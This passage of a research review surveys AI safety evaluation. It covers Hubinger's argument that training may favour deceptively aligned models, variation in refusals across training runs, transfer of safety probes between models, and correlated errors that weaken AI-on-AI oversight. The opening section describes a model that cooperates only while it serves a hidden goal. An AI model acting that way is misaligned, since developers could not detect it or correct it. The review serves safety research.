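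Hubinger describes two ways these biases might work. Under high path dependence, repeated runs of the same training can produce very different models, depending on what each run learns along the way. Under low path dependence, similar runs produce essentially the same simple solution. He cites the 100 fine-tuned BERT models that McCoy and colleagues compared as evidence for high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence includes small networks that perform poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learn the exact solution. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible, along with many cases in between.

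He then compares three kinds of model. All of them fully understand what the developers want and perform perfectly in training:

- an internally aligned model has the intended goal itself
- a corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it
- a deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and does what the developers want for as long as that serves its own goal

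If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things matters. Hubinger expects a model to start with rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right" instead of "get the coin". As it learns more about the world, including its own training, its understanding of the intended goal becomes more accurate than these substitutes. Training can close this gap in three ways. It can correct the substitutes one by one, with each correction improving performance less than the last. It can make the model aim for what it knows the developers want, but getting that aim exactly right also takes many steps. Or it can turn a substitute into a long-term goal, after which the model works out that cooperating for now serves that goal. Hubinger thinks the third route is the shortest and brings the largest immediate gain, so training would tend to take it.

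If path dependence is low, only the properties of the final solution matter. Hubinger considers two of them, simplicity and speed. Simplicity favours deceptive models, because they can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while a complex intended goal takes a lot of information to specify. Speed favours the other two kinds of model, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning about why it should cooperate. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more, since developers keep building models that can do more computation.

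He therefore concludes that deception is the likely default whether path dependence is low or high. If it is low, every run reaches the same solution. If that solution is deceptive, retraining would not remove the problem and comparing runs would not reveal it. With high path dependence, some runs might avoid deception, but developers would have to examine each run separately, and they could not identify the deceptive ones by their behaviour in training.

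One weakness of the simplicity argument is that a deceptive model must also fully understand the intended goal to imitate an aligned model. All three kinds of model therefore contain this information, and a corrigible model needs only a way to refer to it. The deceptive model's advantage is then the difference in complexity between a short reference and a simple goal, which may be small. Hubinger replies in part that the reference is hard to get exactly right. He calls his conclusion a best guess and says that real models will almost certainly be messier than his three types. The talk presents no case in which training produced a deceptive model, so it gives much stronger support to the claim that convergence would not guarantee safety than to any particular probability of deception.

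### How well one model's refusals predict another's

Chang and colleagues measured how far a safety evaluation of one model applies to another trained in the same way. They used 25 training corpora with different sources and filtering. For each corpus, they took three base models pretrained with different seeds and gave each the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They gave every model 3,212 prompts that it should refuse, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

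They then correlated these failure rates between pairs of models. The correlation measures whether two models fail on the same prompts, not whether they fail equally often. In this invented example, model A fails twice as often as model B, but their correlation is 1. Models A and C fail equally often, and their correlation is 0.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
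| 2 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, and this noise lowers the correlation even between identical models. Chang and colleagues corrected for it with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

The researchers estimated ρ_A and ρ_B, the reliabilities of the two models' failure rates, by comparing one half of each model's answers with the other half. If the measured correlation is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.80.

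| What the two models have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Using a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations were in the same order for every recipe. The researchers tried a different set of safety examples on one recipe, and the gap between the same run and a new run barely changed.

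Repeating a run with its original seed made the resulting models only slightly more similar. The original and two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs that used the same recipe with different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, made no detectable difference. The training recipe and seed are not enough to recreate a model's exact pattern of refusals, so a developer who wants to preserve that pattern has to keep the weights.

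The data mattered more for how often a model failed. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. Even so, comparing recipes using one model from each was unreliable, and 23.4% of such comparisons ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Using three base models reduced this error to 1.99 points.

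The automatic judge used to identify refusals missed many of them. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, which fell to 28% after a correction based on checked answers. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar answers, it could have made models from the same run look more alike than they were. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves. Models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.156 with these labels and by 0.203 with the judge's labels for the same answers.

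### Variation from fine-tuning, sampling and late pretraining

The safety-training seed hardly changed which prompts Chang and colleagues' models failed on, but fine-tuning seeds can noticeably change how often a model fails. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary instructions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every case, although the training data contained nothing about safety. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of this difference came from random sampling of the answers.

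The variation was similar in size in a somewhat larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of fine-tuning it. The seeds differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for unsafe answers and 8.0 points on one measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. Testing more than two seeds could reveal a wider range.

Even a single trained model can refuse a request one time and comply the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than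 one label.

At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. For one Llama model, a single answer matched the most common label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1. The model was least consistent on copyright requests, where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear, and most consistent on requests about self-harm. With one answer per prompt, random variation in sampling can therefore look like a difference between two models. Chang and colleagues largely avoided this by collecting 20 answers per prompt.

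Two models can also pass the same tests and then respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. After identical supervised fine-tuning, all six scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, ability and following instructions.

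The same preference training then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the copy that had last seen web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had last seen safety text. Both copies learned a simple arithmetic task equally well through reinforcement learning, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in one and 6.1 in the other. Most of the safety text's protection disappeared when ordinary web text came after it.

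Lu and colleagues varied the training data, so their result does not show how much two otherwise identical training runs would differ by chance. It does show that models with equal test scores can differ in a way that affects safety later. The effect shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the same 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than becoming better at recognising harm.

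### How worrying the differences are

Testing one run still reveals a good deal about the others. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and means that one run's failure rates account for about 66% of the variation in another's. Chang and colleagues also found that, on the tenth of prompts that each model failed on most often, a model from another run of the same recipe failed only about 7% less often.

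Some of this agreement, however, arises because certain prompts are easy or hard for every model. For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate how difficult each request and each phrasing was in general. Once they removed both effects, the gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. A test on one run is therefore a better guide to weaknesses that most models share than to those that depend on a particular combination of request and phrasing.

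Larger models may differ less between training runs, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that their predictions reconverge more. The evidence on refusals is less clear. On one recipe, the gap between the same run and a new run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The drop at 1 billion is consistent with larger models differing less, but we can't extrapolate from three small sizes to a frontier model. Frontier models also receive much more safety training than these models did.

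Differences between training runs matter less for behaviour that developers can test in the model they release. They matter more when a developer relies on old results for a retrained model, or when researchers study one open model and draw conclusions about others. They also matter in rare situations that no test covers, which are the main concern in goal misgeneralisation and deceptive alignment.

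### Disagreement between runs as a warning

Differences between runs can also be useful. If several models trained the same way give different answers to a new input, training probably did not determine how to handle it, and a developer could pass the case to a person or have the system decline. In the maze experiments, the agents all reached the yellow line in training, but when later given a choice between a green line and a gem, some went to the line and others to the gem. Comparing several agents would have revealed that their goal was ambiguous, whereas a single agent would have gone to one of the two with no sign of the ambiguity.

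Suppose that, for a certain request, each training run has a 70% chance of producing a model that refuses and a 30% chance of producing one that complies. Three runs would then disagree 63% of the time and five runs 83% of the time:

chance of disagreement = 1 − 0.7ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ, where n is the number of runs

For this purpose, the models should come from separate pretraining runs. Copies of one base model with different safety-training seeds take less compute to train, but with a correlation of 0.984, they would seldom differ on anything that depends on pretraining.

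Comparing training runs gives no warning when they all make the same mistake. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran past the coin whatever the seed, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Deceptively aligned models would also agree as long as each had a reason to behave well. Agreement between runs is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though disagreement is still a good reason for caution.

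### What testing several runs would cost and show

The amount of compute developers need depends on which part of the process they repeat. Sampling more answers from a finished model takes little, and Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Repeating the fine-tuning takes more compute, but still far less than repeating pretraining. Two extra pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 30,000 processor hours, by Chang and colleagues' figures. For a frontier model, two extra runs would roughly triple the cost of pretraining, which is the largest single cost of training.

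A few extra training runs would reveal common flaws but not rare ones. If a share s of runs produces a model with a certain flaw that testers would recognise, the chance that at least one of n runs shows it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the flaw | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |

The last row roughly matches the rarest behaviours among the 512 maze agents. Even a 50% chance of finding a flaw that rare would require about 350 training runs, which is feasible for a maze agent but not for a large language model.

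Developers could instead pretrain a small model several times on the large model's data. This would show, at a small fraction of the cost, which safety findings change from run to run at that size. If larger models do vary less between runs, the small runs would exaggerate the variation, so a finding that held in all of them would be more likely to hold if the large model were retrained. But the small runs could not test abilities that appear only in large models, including the understanding of its own training that a model needs for deceptive alignment.

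## Whether sameness across models matters for safety

A safety finding about one model applies more widely if separate training runs produce similar internal representations, because researchers who find a concept inside one model can look for it in others. But similar models may also make the same mistakes, and then researchers can't use one model to catch the other's errors.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

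In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that certain high-level concepts are natural ways to describe the world, so many kinds of mind, human or artificial, will come to use roughly the same ones. For example, a gas contains a vast number of molecules, but its effects at a distance depend almost entirely on a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Any system that predicts those effects has reason to track these numbers. If the hypothesis also holds for concepts such as deception, researchers could expect to find them in many different models.

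Wentworth and David Lorell later gave the idea a formal core, the natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: given Λ, the two parts carry no further information about each other
- redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ

Suppose someone picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and flips it 1,000 times. If you know which coin was picked, neither the first 500 flips nor the last 500 help you predict the other half. If you don't know, you can identify the coin almost with certainty from either half. The choice of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

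Two models that each use a natural latent for the same system must use equivalent ones. Call the latents Λ and M, and let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the system. By redundancy, X₁ alone determines M, and so does X₂ alone. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Two independent quantities can both determine M only if M is constant, so M is fixed once Λ is known. The same argument with Λ and M swapped shows that M determines Λ. The latents therefore carry the same information, although the models may encode it differently.

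The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about the system and that each contains a natural latent. It doesn't show that training produces natural latents, or that the concepts most important for safety qualify. Whether a statement is deceptive, for example, may depend on one detail of the situation that can't be inferred from the rest.

### Reusing a probe after further training

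Researchers can test the hopeful view by training a probe on one model and applying it to another. The easier case is when the second model was fine-tuned from the first. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models fine-tuned from that base: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1.

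He measured success by the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. On the main test set, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although fine-tuning had rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17° to 35°. A rotation of 30° does little harm because the old probe still picks up cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation.

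The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what carried over was sensitivity to alarming language. Each pair of models shared a base, so the result shows what survives fine-tuning but doesn't show what separately trained models have in common. Tsatsos cites earlier work on models with planted hidden behaviour. In that work, directions that detected the behaviour transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

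### Carrying directions between separately trained models

A direction found in one model usually has no meaning in another model's coordinates. Suppose harmful requests shift model A's activations by (1, 0) and model B's by (0, 1). A probe that reads only the first coordinate would detect harmful requests in A but not in B. *PRISM* (2026) describes a common solution, in which researchers give both models the same harmless inputs, fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and use that map to translate the direction. The translated direction should also work on harmful inputs if the two models arrange those inputs in similar ways.

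*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) tests this with steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The best translation method restricted the map to rotations and reflections, and it outperformed unrestricted linear regression. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, described each activation relative to others from the same model, which removed the need for a map. He trained a probe to detect deception in one family of small models and tested it on two others.

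| What researchers carried over | Result in the other model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for eight categories of meaning (Picozzi) | 66% correct | 72% within one model, 12.5% by chance |
| Probe for deception (Nyoma) | AUC of 0.93 | 0.5 by chance |
| Steering directions (*Atlas-Alignment*) | 5.6 points lower on a faithfulness score | the model's own directions |

Broad categories of meaning therefore transfer well, whereas Usama and Chang's correctness probe barely beat guessing. The deception result is less secure than its score suggests, because the probe may partly have recognised the type of prompt. Most of the lies followed a role-play prompt, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. When the format of the lies changed along with the model, the AUC fell to 0.82. The direction also failed to control whether the model lied. Adding it to an honest answer's activations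 never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never turned a lie into the truth in eight more.

Steering can also transfer unevenly. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), translated directions made a model answer in some languages but not others, and worked better for more common languages. Directions for following format instructions transferred less well.

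A transferred probe also keeps the faults of the original. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes in Llama-3.3-70B detected the kind of falsehood they were trained on almost perfectly, but that truth probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with the user. Even a perfect translation to another model would not make these probes detect such lies.

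### One screening tool or two

Concern about sameness predates large language models. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as farms that all plant one crop can lose it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease.

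In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants with either its own recruiters or an algorithm that is available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. In this invented example, there are two good applicants and one poor one:

| Who ranks the applicants | Poor applicant first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
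| A firm's own recruiters | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The shared algorithm | 0% | 55% | 45% |

The algorithm is more accurate, and the two firms' recruiters make independent errors. If both firms use the algorithm, the first always hires a good applicant, but the second must take the next name on the same list, who is the poor applicant 55% of the time. Averaged over the random order, each firm's chance of hiring the poor applicant is 27.5%. The other combinations follow in the same way:

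| This firm uses | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 26% | 30% |
| The algorithm | 11% | 27.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and end up at 27.5%, although they would have been at 26% if both had kept their recruiters. The theorem is that, under two general conditions on the rankings, there is always a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

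The loss is small in this example, and later work gives reason to doubt that it is usually serious. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms can do much better by taking their competitors into account instead of all pursuing the top-ranked applicants.

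Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given candidate is left jobless under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings. The chance is one third in both cases because the number of jobs is the same. They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information that several different ones could pool. One could combine several algorithms into one, but they are unsure whether that is feasible in practice.

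### How often models make the same mistake

Pooling also matters when one model checks another's work. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of dangerous outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%:

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation. The second checker then catches fewer than half of the outputs that the first one misses.

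*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both answer a question incorrectly. The data are multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
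| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more even after the researchers accounted for these factors. They estimate that agreement rises by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

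They also simulated hiring with these models. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. The firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models were correlated, and the worst when they all used the same model.

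### Judges that favour similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared models using chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). CAPA corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models often agree just because both are right. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, which van der Wal and colleagues used to compare training runs. In CAPA, observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each samples from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76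 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5.

In one study, nine models judged other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy could explain some of this, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and may also be more similar to a good judge. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A judge from another company may therefore still give higher scores to models that are similar to it.

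Similarity also limited what one model could learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models had differed more before this training.

Finally, they divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA rose with capability. They warn that people may come to rely on AI oversight just as models' mistakes become harder to find and more alike. The newest models in these studies date from about the end of 2024, so the tests do not show whether the trend has continued.

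### Difficult questions, tempting answers and wrong answer keys

Both measures assume that independent models would be equally likely to fail on every question. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge this assumption in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Even if their errors on each question are independent, the models will be both right or both wrong 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The assumption would predict only 50%, because each model scores 50% overall.

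Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboards from the study of correlated errors, adjusting for an estimate of each question's difficulty, including how tempting each wrong option was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models themselves. If every model has the same blind spot, the affected questions simply look hard. OpenAI's models appeared almost unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but correlated when the researchers added other companies' models. On HELM, the researchers could not tell whether there was real monoculture. On Hugging Face, models clustered more by developer and family than by accuracy or subject strengths, and the researchers concluded that some monoculture remains.

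Their criticism applies mainly to the amount of agreement. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty may not explain why agreement rises with capability.

The questions themselves can also produce shared errors:

- Examiners write wrong options to match common mistakes. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test built from finance exams, models' wrong answers were more concentrated on one option than chance predicts for 94% of the hard questions analysed. The paper cautions that this does not establish a shared internal mechanism.
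- A model may prefer a particular letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern of shared errors across 24 models, beyond overall skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended on a single model.
- The answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found such errors in MMLU-Pro, which supplied questions for both studies of model agreement. Two models that both give the right answer to such a question would count as making the same mistake.

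Models also share errors on questions without multiple-choice options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by small models. Different models' errors had correlations of 0.40 to 0.69 after a general trend with the size of the quantity was removed. Excluding the 5.5% of questions with possible answer-key errors changed little. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than others, so shared ancestry does not seem to be the main cause in this case.

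### Whether similar representations lead to similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues suggest that converging representations might explain their results, but neither they nor Goel and colleagues measured any activations. Alternatively, two models may have read the same misconception many times in their training text, or learned from answers written by the same stronger model. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend in instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with shared fine-tuning contributing to it but doesn't establish that it does.

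Models with similar representations can still make different mistakes, and similar mistakes can occur even when the representations differ.

The available evidence shows no simple link between how similar two models' representations are and whether they make the same mistakes. Usama and Chang found that average CKA, a measure of representational similarity, was 0.959 on problems that both models got wrong, 0.935 on problems that only one got right, and 0.897 on problems that both got right. If similar representations led to the same outcome, CKA should be lowest on the problems that only one model got right. But untrained models had even higher CKA in that study, so these differences may mean little. A better test would be whether pairs of models with more similar representations share more mistakes, after accounting for accuracy, difficulty and common training data.

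For now, a developer who wants one model to check another independently has to compare their mistakes on the task, because model names and companies are a poor guide to whether those mistakes will differ. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.
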